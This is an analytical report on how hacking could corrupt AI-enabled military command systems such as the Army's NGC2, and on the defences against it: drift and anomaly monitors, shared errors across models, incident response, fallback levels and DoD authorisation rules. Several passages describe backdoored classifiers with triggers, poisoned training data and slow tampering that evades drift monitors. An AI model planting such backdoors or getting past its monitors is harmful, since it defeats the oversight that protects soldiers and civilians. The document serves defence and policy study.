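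An enemy can benefit from a hack even after the defenders discover it. Once a staff learns that an intruder altered some of its data, it has to wonder whether the rest is accurate, and that doubt can keep disrupting operations after the intruder has lost access. Loss of trust may even be the enemy's main aim, in which case it would let the staff find the tampering shortly before an offensive, when there is no time to investigate properly.

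In the invented headquarters, reviewers who know about the tampering might catch 90% of the wrong nominations, reducing wrong strikes from 25 to 5. But if they also reject 30% of the 950 correct nominations, 285 real military targets survive each day. This would continue after engineers had removed the intruder, until the reviewers regained their confidence. Whether such caution is justified depends on the targets. It may well be for a list of warehouses, but that is less clear if the list includes launchers that are firing at cities.

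An air defence crew that no longer trusts the label on its screen will want to confirm it by voice. A cruise missile that flies at 250 metres a second and appears on radar 30 kilometres away arrives in two minutes, so a 45-second call uses more than a third of the time available.

A combat system's correct output does not always prevent a mistake. In July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending, as an attacker would. They seem to have misread the display under stress rather than distrusted it. O'Connor notes that investigators blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel, and the ship had almost no AI. Still, the case suggests that an army would take a risk if it responded to a hack by telling crews to rely on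 their instincts.

In supply, distrust spreads from unit to unit. In a hypothetical example, 20 battalions each need 100 tonnes a day, and there are exactly enough trucks to carry 2,000 tonnes. Ten battalions stop trusting the forecast and request 130 tonnes to be safe. Requests now total 2,300 tonnes, so the supply staff cuts them all by the same proportion. The cautious battalions receive 113 tonnes each, and the honest ones receive 87. The honest battalions then learn to inflate their requests too, and the forecasting model learns from the inflated figures. The forecasts get worse even though everyone is acting reasonably and the enemy has no further access to the system.

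An enemy may only need to claim falsely that it has hacked the system and publish a few documents from another source as proof. A staff with complete activity logs could check the claim in hours or days. The NGC2 prototype of September 2025 kept no record of what users did, so nobody could have disproved such a claim.

### The system is slow or absent

The effects of an outage last longer than the outage. The hypothetical headquarters receives 1,000 target nominations a day, or about 42 an hour. If an attacker disables the software for six hours and the staff can process only ten an hour by hand, 190 nominations will be waiting when the system is restored. If the restored system can process 60 an hour, it reduces the backlog by only 18 an hour because new nominations keep arriving, so clearing it takes more than ten hours. By then many of the waiting targets will have moved, so a sensible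 staff would discard the oldest reports of mobile targets and search for them again.

A short outage does little harm to supply, because trucks already on the road keep going and units hold some stock. After a day or two, the staff no longer knows who has used what, and the most active units are likely to run short first. Troops on the move can usually continue with their last orders, but they lose track of one another, which raises the risk of friendly fire. Air defence suffers at once. A battery with its own radar can still defend the area around it, but it loses the warning from distant sensors and the coordination that stops two batteries from firing at the same missile while another gets through.

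A slow system can be worse than one that has plainly failed. People switch to fallback procedures when the screen goes blank, but they keep using a map that lags because each delay looks temporary. A column driving at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 13 kilometres in 20 minutes, so a map that is 20 minutes old can show it on the wrong side of a town. An attacker might therefore prefer to slow the data down and leave the system running.

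Any outage also hurts more once a headquarters has given up the staff who used to do the work by hand.

### The enemy reads the predictions

An enemy who can read the system learns where an army's units are and what the army expects to happen, and can then plan something the army does not expect.

Probasco and colleagues compare some military forecasts to predicting an opponent's move in rock, paper, scissors, where no amount of data removes the uncertainty. If the opponent can see the forecast, it becomes worse than useless. For example, if an army moves its reserves north because it forecasts that the enemy will probably attack there, an enemy who has read the forecast will attack in the south.

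Supply forecasts may be the most valuable information to steal, partly because people guard them less carefully than war plans. If a forecast shows that a battery will run out of shells on Thursday afternoon, the enemy can time an advance for then. With a list of how many interceptors each air defence site has left, the enemy can decide where to send cheap drones first and expensive missiles afterwards. A convoy's planned route is enough to set up an ambush.

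The enemy can also use its access to improve its deceptions. Normally, an army that puts out decoy tanks has to guess whether they worked. If the army can read the other side's map, it can see within minutes which decoys the software classified as tanks and which the software ignored, then repaint the ones that failed.

A spy who acts too freely on such knowledge risks revealing the theft. During the Second World War, Allied codebreakers read messages about the supply ships on which Axis forces in North Africa depended. Before attacking a convoy, the Allies often sent a reconnaissance aircraft where the crew would see it, so that the enemy would think the aircraft had found the convoy. An enemy inside a modern command system would likewise have to pass up some opportunities, which would reduce the harm but make the theft harder to notice. An army that kept finding empty positions might blame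 bad luck for months.

### Escalation in a nuclear crisis

Hacking a command system could also change how a crisis develops between nuclear powers. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a wargame that tested this. Its 580 players acted as leaders in a crisis between two nuclear-armed states. The researchers varied whether players had a cyber exploit that could disable the enemy's nuclear command and control, and whether their own command and control had a similar vulnerability.

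In the games, players who knew about a vulnerability in their own system showed no immediate inclination to launch. This gave little support to the common fear that leaders will use their nuclear weapons first if they think they may lose control of them. The greater danger came from overconfidence among players who held an exploit. They became more willing to attack the enemy's nuclear forces because they trusted the exploit to prevent retaliation, but a real exploit might stop working the day before an attack if the enemy installed a patch.

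Vulnerability had a slower effect. It encouraged players to give lower-level commanders advance authority to launch, or to automate the response, so that an enemy could not prevent retaliation by cutting off the leadership. Both measures raise the risk of an accidental launch.

Players in a wargame do not live with the results, so the findings are better evidence of how people reason than of how often they would escalate. The findings also concern nuclear command, while systems such as NGC2 direct conventional forces. But the pressure to delegate probably exists in a conventional war too. A division that expects to lose its link to higher headquarters has good reason to let its batteries, or its software, fire without approval. The threat of hacking would then lead the division to drop the step that was meant to catch a hacked recommendation.

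James Acton (2018) argued in *Escalation through Entanglement* that some satellites and communication links serve both nuclear and conventional forces. A state that finds an intruder in such a system cannot easily tell whether the intruder came to watch tank movements or to prepare a nuclear strike.

### Whether a human decision is enough

Officials and companies often answer worries about military AI by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed this was true at Minab, according to EconoTimes. Human review does offer some protection against hacking, because an attacker who corrupts a recommendation still has to get it past an officer, who may know things that are not in the system. In the table above, the invented headquarters makes 50 wrong strikes when its data is tampered with and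 no one reviews the recommendations. Reviewers who catch half of the errors prevent 25 of those strikes.

But if Petraeus is right, Minab is also evidence that a human decision can fail to stop a strike based on bad data. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target. Trabucco and Larsen warn that the volume of data may overwhelm human oversight. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts need to know when to question a machine's recommendation. That skill helps most when a recommendation looks odd, and a competent intruder will avoid creating odd ones.

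Review is a weaker check when reviewers rely on the same data, and giving them more time does not fix this. Adding a second reviewer who also catches half of the wrong nominations would cut 25 wrong strikes to 12 or 13, provided that the two reviewers make unrelated mistakes. If both consult the same false map, they will mostly miss the same errors, and the number will stay close to 25, even with ten reviewers.

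Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that who decides matters less than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". In Lewis's experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can make the same errors faster. Checking results would also help expose tampering, since a run of strikes on empty buildings is a sign that something is wrong with the target list.

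There is little evidence that the US military has built up this kind of checking. ProPublica reports that Trump officials sidelined a Pentagon plan to prevent civilian deaths, which left attacks with limited scrutiny in advance. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found that civilian harm increased when US forces introduced early versions of Maven in Somalia, and found no evidence that the software reduced it. The increase may have had other causes, such as a change in the number or location of strikes.

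*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) criticises the lack of a rule requiring a pause and an independent audit after grave civilian harm. Such a rule would stop tampered data from causing more wrong strikes while investigators looked for the cause. It would also give an enemy a reason to engineer one terrible mistake to halt a campaign. Pausing only strikes on targets that came from the same data would reduce that incentive.

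How well a human decision protects an operation therefore depends a good deal on the task, which fits the argument by Wood and colleagues that objections to one kind of military AI do not always apply to another. A supply officer with a telephone and half a day is a strong safeguard against a false forecast, but an air defence crew with 60 seconds and one screen is a weak one. For targeting fixed buildings, the human safeguard falls between these two, and it could be much stronger because buildings do not move and there is usually time to look again.

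The second look has to come from outside the targeting system, so that an intruder who has altered the military's own records cannot control what the analyst sees. At Minab, a commercial satellite image from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. If an analyst needs five minutes to find and study a recent image from an independent supplier, checking 1,000 targets would take about 83 hours, or one day with four analysts on duty around the clock. Five minutes is a guess, clouds can hide a site, and many schools and clinics look like any other building from above. Even so, the checks would cost very little compared with the strikes.

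## Detecting a compromise and carrying on without the AI

A headquarters cannot count on keeping every intruder out, so it also has to detect attacks, limit the damage and keep operating. Detecting an attack is probably the hardest of these.

### What a unit can monitor

Monitoring software can check users' accounts for unusual activity and also compare the data a model receives with its training data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) distinguishes feature drift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in how the inputs relate to the right answer. Snow that turns every vehicle in the drone video white is feature drift. Concept drift occurs if the enemy starts carrying missiles in civilian lorries, because the pictures look the same but the right label has changed.

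Concept drift is harder to detect because someone has to know the right answers, and a staff may not learn for weeks whether a building was a headquarters. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, lists some substitutes for the right answers, such as tracking how uncertain the model is or comparing it with another model. A unit can also watch the model's outputs. If the share of vehicles that a classifier labels as lorries jumps from 60% to 75% overnight, somebody should check the images.

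A drift monitor is poorly suited to catching a single altered grid reference because detecting a shift takes many samples, as *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) points out. Anomaly detection instead looks for a single unusual case. A unit needs both, but neither will catch a false coordinate that looks ordinary.

Staff can also slip test cases with known answers into live work, such as a file on a building they know is a school. This is one of the few ways to measure how often the software, or the officer who reviews its output, makes mistakes, but it requires many cases. If tampering makes a model fail on 5% of cases, a batch of 20 test cases will produce no errors about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Test cases will not reveal a backdoor unless one of them contains the trigger. Staff also need a reliable way to stop a test file before it becomes an order. An intruder who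 can tell which files are tests can avoid tampering with them.

According to Microsoft, many organisations do not yet monitor their AI systems for the right signals and may first learn of a problem from customers or social media. An army with the same gap in monitoring might not discover a problem until after it had struck an empty building.

### Why war makes this hard

The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with CISA, the FBI and allied agencies, gives a rule of thumb for telling drift from an attack. Gradual changes in a model's performance are more likely to be drift, and abrupt, dramatic ones are more likely to be an attack.

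The rule is reasonable for a bank, but in war it can both raise false alarms and miss real attacks. When an offensive begins, ammunition use may triple within an hour, drones film unfamiliar ground, and officers open files they have never needed. A monitor trained on peacetime data would flag all of this. A patient intruder who raises a fuel forecast by 0.5% a day, however, will have raised it by 16% after a month without any abrupt change. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that data can also change in ways that commonly used drift detectors miss.

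The best field evidence comes from Ivy Mass, a spring 2026 exercise in Colorado in which the Army attacked the 4th Infantry Division's NGC2 network with jammers and cyber teams. When soldiers knew they were being jammed, they switched on their sensing equipment and responded, but when the opposing force only weakened their links, they assumed it was a fault and spent their time troubleshooting. Lt. Col. John Brasher, who commanded the opposing force, told Breaking Defense that weakening the network was "more helpful than just shutting it down", because a unit that has plainly lost its network finds workarounds (*Inside the Army's efforts to jam its own forces*, 2026).

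Algorithms under development for NGC2 are supposed to help users tell a fault from jamming, but Breaking Defense gives no results for them.

When the AI's output changes unexpectedly, staff can look for an explanation outside the system. If the ammunition forecast doubles, for example, they can ask the batteries by radio whether they are firing more.

### Most alarms are false

Suppose software makes 10,000 recommendations and an intruder has altered 10 of them. A detector catches 90% of the altered ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 9 real alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about one alarm in 12 is real, although the detector seems very accurate.

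The general formula is:

share of alarms that are real = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

Here b is the share of recommendations the intruder has altered, c is the share of those the detector catches, and f is the share of sound recommendations it wrongly flags. The result is low because b is only 0.1%. If the intruder had altered 1,000 recommendations instead of 10, about 91% of the alarms would be real. An intruder who changes very little is therefore harder to detect, because there is less to find and the real alarms are harder to pick out among the false ones.

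If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, 109 of them take about 18 hours of staff time. During an offensive, unfamiliar conditions might raise the false-alarm rate from 1% to 5%. The staff would then need 85 hours to check about 509 alarms, of which only one in 57 would be real. Officers who keep finding false alarms will start to dismiss new ones without reading them.

Engineers can make the detector less sensitive to reduce false alarms, but it will then miss more altered recommendations. A setting that wrongly flags only 0.1% of sound recommendations might catch only half of the altered ones. It would raise about 15 alarms, 5 of them real, and miss the other 5 altered recommendations.

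An alarm that is right one time in 12 is still useful if responding takes little effort. A flagged recommendation is about 80 times as likely to be corrupt as one picked at random, which easily justifies checking a fresh satellite image, but not halting the campaign. If this check also catches 90% of altered recommendations and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones, about eight real alarms remain for every false one. This holds only if the check's errors are independent of the detector's.

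### What agreement between two sources is worth

Suppose an enemy can deceive each of two sources 10% of the time. If the sources fail independently, the enemy deceives both 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If they share a weakness, so that whatever fools one also fools the other, the figure can be as high as 10%, at which point the second source adds no protection.

For cases in between, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula:

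P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated. If both error rates are 10%, the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09ρ, which equals 1% when ρ is 0 and 10% when ρ is 1.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) notes that models trained on similar data tend to make correlated errors. Two vehicle classifiers from different companies may have learned from the same few photographs of a rare missile launcher, so both could misclassify a launcher that looks different from those photographs.

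Buying models from different companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 language models judge true and false claims. In one set of tests, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same family of models and 0.26 for pairs from different families. If each model were wrong 10% of the time, that difference would reduce the rate at which both were wrong from 4.2% to 3.3%. In the actual tests, pairing models from different families slightly lowered the rate at which both accepted a false claim under one method of reading their answers and slightly raised it under another.

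Larger panels do not solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine leading models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate to each other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli calculates the number of independent votes that a panel is worth as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

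where k is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the answer is about 2.2. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. Similarly, in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model.

Better models may make this worse. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and found that more accurate ones tend to share more of their errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models making rough numerical estimates tended to miss on the same questions and in the same direction. Averaging several models' forecasts of shell consumption could therefore still leave a battery short.

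These studies measured ordinary mistakes by language models, not errors caused by attacks. Models could share fewer errors under attack, because a backdoor planted in one model's training data need not exist in another. This is why the NSA recommends combining several distinct models. But an attacker can also design an attack to work on several models, and in the prompt injection competition many attacks that worked on one model worked on others.

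Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check that does not require knowing the right answer. If a model answers yes when asked whether a bridge is intact, and yes again when asked separately whether it is destroyed, one of its answers must be wrong. If two models both accept the same pair of opposite claims, they must share an error. Among the text answers, such contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted. This check would not expose an intruder who had changed the bridge's record, because the models would then give wrong but consistent answers.

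For a command system, this suggests spending money on a different kind of evidence, such as radar or commercial satellite images, before another model.

### Responding to a compromised model

Suppose an analyst discovers on Thursday that a vehicle classifier has been labelling some tanks as lorries since an update on Monday. Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2025), from an industry group, describes how a business should handle such an incident. In a headquarters, the response might go like this:

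1. Isolate the model. The staff cuts the classifier off from the map and the planning software, as the division's tools already do automatically with suspicious applications. Someone on duty needs the authority to do this without calling a meeting.
2. Preserve evidence. Engineers copy the weights, settings, logs and recent inputs. The coalition recommends making copies before containing the incident, so that containment does not destroy evidence. A headquarters that is firing at the classifier's targets may not be able to wait. It can cut the connections first, as long as nobody restarts the computer or deletes anything before the engineers have made their copies.
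3. Return to a trusted version. Engineers load an earlier version and check its hash. If a dishonest labeller had been at work since the spring, last week's version may contain the same backdoor, so they may have to go back further and lose what the model has since learned about new enemy vehicles. If the intruder altered the incoming data instead of the model, changing versions will achieve nothing.
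4. Trace the decisions that used the bad output. The staff starts with orders that nobody has carried out yet, because it can still cancel them.
5. Warn allied users. A first warning should go out as soon as the staff has isolated the model, by a channel the intruder cannot read. A precise warning, such as one not to trust lorry labels made since Monday, lets allies keep using everything else. A vague one may make them distrust the whole map.
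6. Restore service in stages. The coalition advises trying to reproduce the attack before putting the system back into use, and monitoring it more closely afterwards. A staff could let the classifier sort old images for a day before it nominates targets again.

Some of these steps will overlap, and their order will depend on the battle. If the classifier is the only means of monitoring a river crossing, the staff may prefer to leave it on for another hour with a person checking every lorry.

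### Why tracing needs records made beforehand

Suppose the classifier contributed to 2,000 recommendations a day from Monday to Thursday, or 8,000 in all. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take 667 hours. If reviewers can use the records to narrow these to the 300 that relied on a lorry label from the updated version, the review takes 25 hours, and five people can finish it in an afternoon.

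To make that search possible, whenever the system makes a recommendation it has to save the time, the model version, the input data and the exact output, along with who approved the recommendation and what order followed. Investigators cannot reconstruct these later, because the map will have changed, and a symbol that merged four reports does not show which four unless the software kept the links. Running the model again may not help, because many models do not give exactly the same answer twice. The coalition therefore stresses saving the raw output.

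The NSA recommends keeping the history of data in a signed record that lets users add entries but not change old ones. An intruder who can edit the record can mislead investigators into clearing the wrong orders. Keeping a copy on a separate network would be safer still.

Civilian systems that keep few records often do so to protect privacy, and Microsoft warns that minimal logging makes it harder to establish what a user saw or what data a model accessed. A field unit is more likely to keep few records because its radio link is weak or its disk is full. It could store complete records locally and send only short summaries, but it would lose the details if the enemy destroyed its vehicle.

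Bad output can also cause errors after the incident ends. If engineers train a new classifier on labels produced during the compromise, it may learn to label tanks as lorries. The records need to show which training sets include the bad labels.

### Fallback levels

While the engineers work, the war goes on. Turning everything off is rarely necessary, and a headquarters can plan several levels of reduced service in advance. They might look like this:

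| Level | What still works | What people take over |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced AI | Image detection and the shared map, without recommendations or agents | Comparing courses of action |
| No AI | The shared map, messages and databases | Labelling images and entering sightings |
| No shared system | Voice radio and the data stored on each tablet | Keeping a separate map at each headquarters |
| Manual | Paper maps, whiteboards and messengers | Everything, including fuel and ammunition sums |

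The right level of fallback depends on what the intruder has reached. Switching off the AI's recommendations is enough if only the planning model is suspect, but it does little if someone has altered the map. Commanders would benefit from deciding beforehand what triggers each level.

Army units already have a similar plan for communications, called a PACE plan, which lists a primary, an alternate, a contingency and an emergency method. *Emulating the invisible threat* (Feeney, 2026) describes soldiers at Ivy Mass working through theirs as simulated jamming cut their links. A PACE plan helps when a link fails, but not when the map is wrong, because the alternate radio will deliver the same false map.

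NGC2 may also make the manual level harder to reach. Small Wars Journal's *When the Screens Go Dark* quotes a 2002 Army research report, which warned that the impact of digital failures in dispersed combat "could be harsh". NGC2 is meant to spread command posts out even further so that the enemy cannot find them, and officers who are far apart cannot easily gather round one paper map when their tablets fail.

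A simple command post can be safer than a large one. The Marine Corps Association's *A New COC* describes a Marine exercise in which the opposing side thought a large command post made of several tents was worth striking, but not a couple of trucks under a camouflage net.

### Losing the system in practice

NGC2 partially failed during the 4th Infantry Division's July 2026 exercise, which involved about 10,000 soldiers. Axios reports that some of them temporarily lost access to parts of the system because of connectivity problems, and soldiers told DefenseScoop that some applications did not show all the data they needed. Neither outlet attributes these problems to an attack.

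Some soldiers had kept whiteboard maps as a backup because, according to Axios, they were still learning to use their new tablets. They may stop keeping the maps as they get better with the tablets, unless commanders order them to continue. A whiteboard can also help reveal tampering. One copied from the tablet an hour ago will repeat any error the tablet had then, but it will show whether someone has since moved a unit on the tablet.

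It is harder to say how well a staff performs after losing its digital tools. Neither Axios nor DefenseScoop reports how long the July outages lasted or how much they slowed the division. The Army may know more, since *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026) reports that over 100 assessors collected data there. But the Army was still working on fuller simulations of degraded networks and hoped to have them for its next experiment.

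According to Feeney, reports of units overcoming interference with their communications rose from two or three in a typical exercise to hundreds in Ivy Mass. This suggests that soldiers learned to work around the interference, though there may also have been far more interference to report. The count does not measure how good their decisions were in the meantime.

Older research compares digital and manual work but doesn't take the digital tools away halfway through. Salmon and Jenkins observed a battle group planning a mission by hand and found the process efficient. *Decisions, decisions….and even more decisions* studied a live trial of a digital planning system and found various flaws in the system. It also criticized how often people claim, without proper testing, that such systems bring faster and better decisions. Planning by hand may therefore slow a staff less than the makers of digital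 tools suggest. But the people Salmon and Jenkins observed were used to planning by hand, and a staff that has relied on NGC2 for three years might do much worse.

Skills fade without practice, and commanders often lack the time to train people in manual methods, according to an essay in War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal. The Army seems to have recognised the problem. In December 2026, Sampson reported in *US Army must hone basics of maps, compasses amid tech frenzy* that it was renewing its emphasis on basic skills for battlefields where GPS and radio may fail. In May 2025 a Missouri Air National Guard unit also flew missions without the internet, GPS or phones to simulate a cyberattack (Task & Purpose, *This National Guard unit went completely analog to simulate a cyber attack*).

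Such a drill would be more informative if the unit planned the same operation with and without its tools and recorded the time and the mistakes. Commanders could then judge whether a suspect system is worse than no system, as they would have to in a real attack. They should also sometimes leave the screens on and make the data slightly wrong, because the soldiers at Ivy Mass coped better with an obvious attack than with one that looked like a fault.

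## Official security rules for military AI

Under US rules, a military staff may not use a vehicle classifier until an official has accepted the security risk. This formal acceptance is called an authorisation to operate, and the person who grants it is the authorising official. Chiulli held that role for the NGC2 prototype. The DoD tailoring guide of July 2025 explains how to apply the department's general process, the Risk Management Framework, to AI.

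### Rating the harm

Suppose a division wants to run a classifier for drone video on a server in a command vehicle. The system's owner first rates the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause. Under federal standards, low means limited harm, moderate means serious harm, and high means severe or catastrophic harm. Military systems keep separate ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability, so there are 27 possible combinations.

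The division would probably rate integrity high, because a false label could lead it to shell a friendly tank. It should rate confidentiality at least moderate, because an enemy who knew which vehicles the classifier misses could exploit that. Availability might be moderate if analysts can still watch the video themselves, and high if the division no longer has enough analysts to do so.

These ratings can go out of date. A classifier that began by sorting old images may end up nominating targets, and a low integrity rating would then be far too low. The guide recommends reviewing the ratings at least whenever the system comes up for reauthorisation. An owner in a hurry has some incentive to leave them unchanged, because higher ratings require more safeguards to be installed and tested.

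### Choosing the controls

A control is a specific safeguard, such as limiting failed logins or keeping a copy of the last working version. The ratings correspond to a standard set of controls for national security systems. The guide suggests priorities for AI at four stages: design, development, use and monitoring. For each stage, one table lists threats and a general remedy, and another lists controls and marks whether each applies to the model, the infrastructure that hosts it, or both. The threats come from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI kept by the research organisation MITRE.

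Some of the listed controls might protect the classifier as follows. The pairing of controls with attacks is illustrative because the guide lists them in separate tables.

| Attack or failure | Control in the guide | What it could mean for the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Someone adds false training images | Provenance (SR-4) | The supplier records where each image came from |
| An insider alters the model | Dual authorisation (CM-5(4)) | Two people have to approve any change |
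| Someone swaps the model file | Integrity checks (SI-7(1)) | Software compares the file's hash with the approved one |
| A thief uses an engineer's account | Monitoring for atypical usage (AC-2(12)) | Unusual activity raises an alarm |
| An update makes the labels worse | Retention of previous configurations (CM-2(3)) | Engineers can reload an earlier version |

The tables in the "threat-to-control mapping" match threats to controls only loosely. For AI in use, the guide lists 23 threats, from model theft to floods of junk data, but gives the same general remedy for all of them, which is to secure the operating environment with measures such as encryption, scanning and monitoring. The table for the development stage has about 200 entries, and 34 of those are general engineering principles and their variants, such as "reduced complexity". An owner worried about one attack has to work out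 which entries would help.

Most of the controls come from a catalogue written for computer systems in general. They protect against stolen accounts and swapped files much better than against decoys or calculated perturbations. A system owner could apply every control in the development table and still have a classifier that mistakes a painted tank for a lorry.

System owners also decide which of the guide's controls are appropriate and feasible. Their security plan must record any departures from the standard set, and they must track any remaining risk until it is resolved. Some freedom makes sense, because a small computer on a drone cannot keep the same logs as a data centre. But two divisions could protect the same classifier quite differently, each with a documented justification.

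The guide leaves out zero trust on the grounds that zero trust protects data whether or not AI is involved. It lists least privilege and several related controls but does not explain how zero-trust checks should treat an AI agent, which an owner might reasonably expect an AI guide to cover. The guide does not apply retroactively to existing systems, but owners are told to use it for updates where feasible and in annual reviews. An older system such as Maven would therefore come under it gradually.

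### Assessing the model

The server needs an authorisation to operate. The model does not, but it goes through a cybersecurity assessment, and the results go into the server's authorisation package. The results include the model's source, its training background, a software bill of materials, and the results of scans and tests. If a scan finds a serious flaw in the server, administrators fix it and the engineers test the model again, because the repair may have changed how the model performs.

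The division also needs a written agreement for each connection to a system outside the classifier's security boundary. The agreement sets out what the two systems exchange and helps network defenders avoid mistaking the AI system's ordinary traffic for an intruder's. NGC2 is meant to connect systems, so the number of agreements could grow quickly.

Adding a model to an authorised system typically does not require a new authorisation, although the authorising official can insist on one, and one is expected under the guide if the risk has changed. This is sensible because a classifier that waited months for each update would soon fail to recognise the enemy's new vehicles. However, a backdoored update could also arrive through this lighter process, and the scans would be unlikely to find it because they mainly detect known software flaws.

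### Accepting the risk

The authorising official reads the package and decides whether to approve the system. If serious flaws remain, the official can refuse, or approve the system with a written justification and a plan for fixing the flaws. A system that has skipped steps or lacks evidence may receive only a conditional authorisation. The guide states that there is "no one-size-fits-all answer" to how much evidence a model needs.

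Authorising officials "are not responsible for model performance", although performance figures should inform their decisions. This division works for ordinary software, where one team can check whether a program calculates correctly and another whether someone can break into it. With a backdoored classifier, however, the wrong label is itself the security failure. Engineers might accept the model because it is 94.9% accurate, and security assessors might accept it because their scans are clean, while an enemy could still use white squares to trigger the wrong label.

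### Monitoring after approval

Once the classifier is in use, the security team must scan the system and review its controls at least once a year. It should also scan whenever someone adds a model. Under the guide, monitoring should cover departures from the model's trained behaviour and junk data sent to influence its output. The guide also warns of attackers who send queries just to make monitoring expensive.

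In certain cases, an authorising official may accept the risk of not monitoring an AI system at all. The reasons must be recorded in a written plan and an exception to policy. This might be reasonable for a drone that transmits nothing for hours, but it would be much harder to justify for a server in a headquarters.

The guide leaves the most difficult choices open, stating that the department's AI office and system owners will probably need to set standards for how often to check performance and how far it may fall. It does advise owners to decide before deployment what would trigger retraining. This seems particularly useful because staff who have already agreed to stop trusting the classifier below a certain accuracy do not have to argue about it during a battle.

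### What the Risk Management Construct changes

On 24 September 2025, 19 days after Chiulli's memo, the Department of War (2025) announced a replacement for the framework the guide was written to fit. The department criticised the old framework as "overly reliant on static checklists and manual processes". The new Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct is supposed to replace occasional assessments with automated, continuous ones.

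It has five phases:

1. Design: engineers build security into the system's architecture.
2. Build: they carry out the design as the system reaches initial operating capability.
3. Test: the system goes through thorough validation and stress tests before full operating capability.
4. Onboard: automated monitoring starts when the system is deployed.
5. Operations: dashboards and alerts show threats in real time.

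Ten principles accompany the phases. They include automation, a focus on the controls that matter most, training, reuse of assessments, and the ability to keep operating under attack.

For the classifier, the main change should come after approval. Under the old process, an official could approve a system using evidence that was months out of date. Approval is now meant to depend on current data, and a new flaw in the server should show up on a dashboard within hours or days. This suits the need to patch quickly much better than an annual review does.

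The order of the first three phases calls for some caution because a system can reach initial operating capability, and a unit might already be relying on it, before the most thorough tests are finished. Automated tools are also better at counting missing patches than at noticing false labels, so the dashboard could show no problems while the classifier labels tanks as lorries on the map.

The announcement contains no rules specific to AI, so the tailoring guide's advice about models is still useful, but an owner has to adapt it to the new phases.

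### The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026

Congress sets defence policy each year in the National Defense Authorization Act. The fiscal 2026 act became law on 18 December 2025, and several of its provisions are relevant to AI command systems.

Section 1512 requires a department-wide policy for AI cybersecurity. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, the policy must address model files that run hostile code, model tampering, data leakage, prompt injection, model theft, jailbreaks and attacks through suppliers. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, and requirements for staff training. The named threats match much of the published research, but the list omits decoys and adversarial perturbations. The department can add them because the list is not exhaustive.

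The same section orders a review of how well the department's current practices work. The resulting report must identify gaps, assess the risks of both authorised and unauthorised AI software, and cover models from companies in foreign countries of concern. The requirement to cover unauthorised software is welcome, because a staff officer who pastes a plan into an unapproved chatbot can expose it even if the approved one is well secured.

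AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework for AI that the department buys, including its weights, source code and training data. The framework must cover insider threats, counterfeit parts, poisoned data, tampering and theft. The most capable AI systems face the strictest requirements and should receive protection similar to that of national security systems. The department must then write the framework into its procurement rules so that contractors have to follow it.

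Congress also directed the department to weigh the security benefits of the requirements against the drawbacks of slowing AI development and deployment when it sets them. This could keep small companies from being overburdened by rules meant for makers of frontier models. It could also give officials a reason to weaken almost any requirement, because they can easily estimate a delay but not the benefit of preventing an attack.

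Section 1533 gives a team until June 2027 to produce a department-wide framework for assessing models, with performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and ethical principles, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). The law firm notes that the Biden administration's 2024 risk framework listed prohibited and high-risk uses of AI, and that the act does not call for a similar list from the Pentagon.

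Section 1509 concerns funds for joint command and control, the effort to link the services' separate systems. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, Section 1503 requires the department to classify its "technical debt" and consider it when allocating resources. This debt is roughly the work the department has put off on its computer systems, and it would include Stanton's three decades of delayed maintenance.

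### Whether the department met its deadlines

The deadline of 180 days after enactment fell on 16 June 2026.

| Requirement | Due | Public evidence of completion |
|---|---|---|
| AI cybersecurity policy (section 1512) | 16 June 2026 | None found |
| Status update on supplier security (section 1513) | 16 June 2026 | None found |
| Report on current AI security practices (section 1512) | 31 August 2026 | None found |
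| Model assessment framework (section 1533) | June 2027 | Not yet due |

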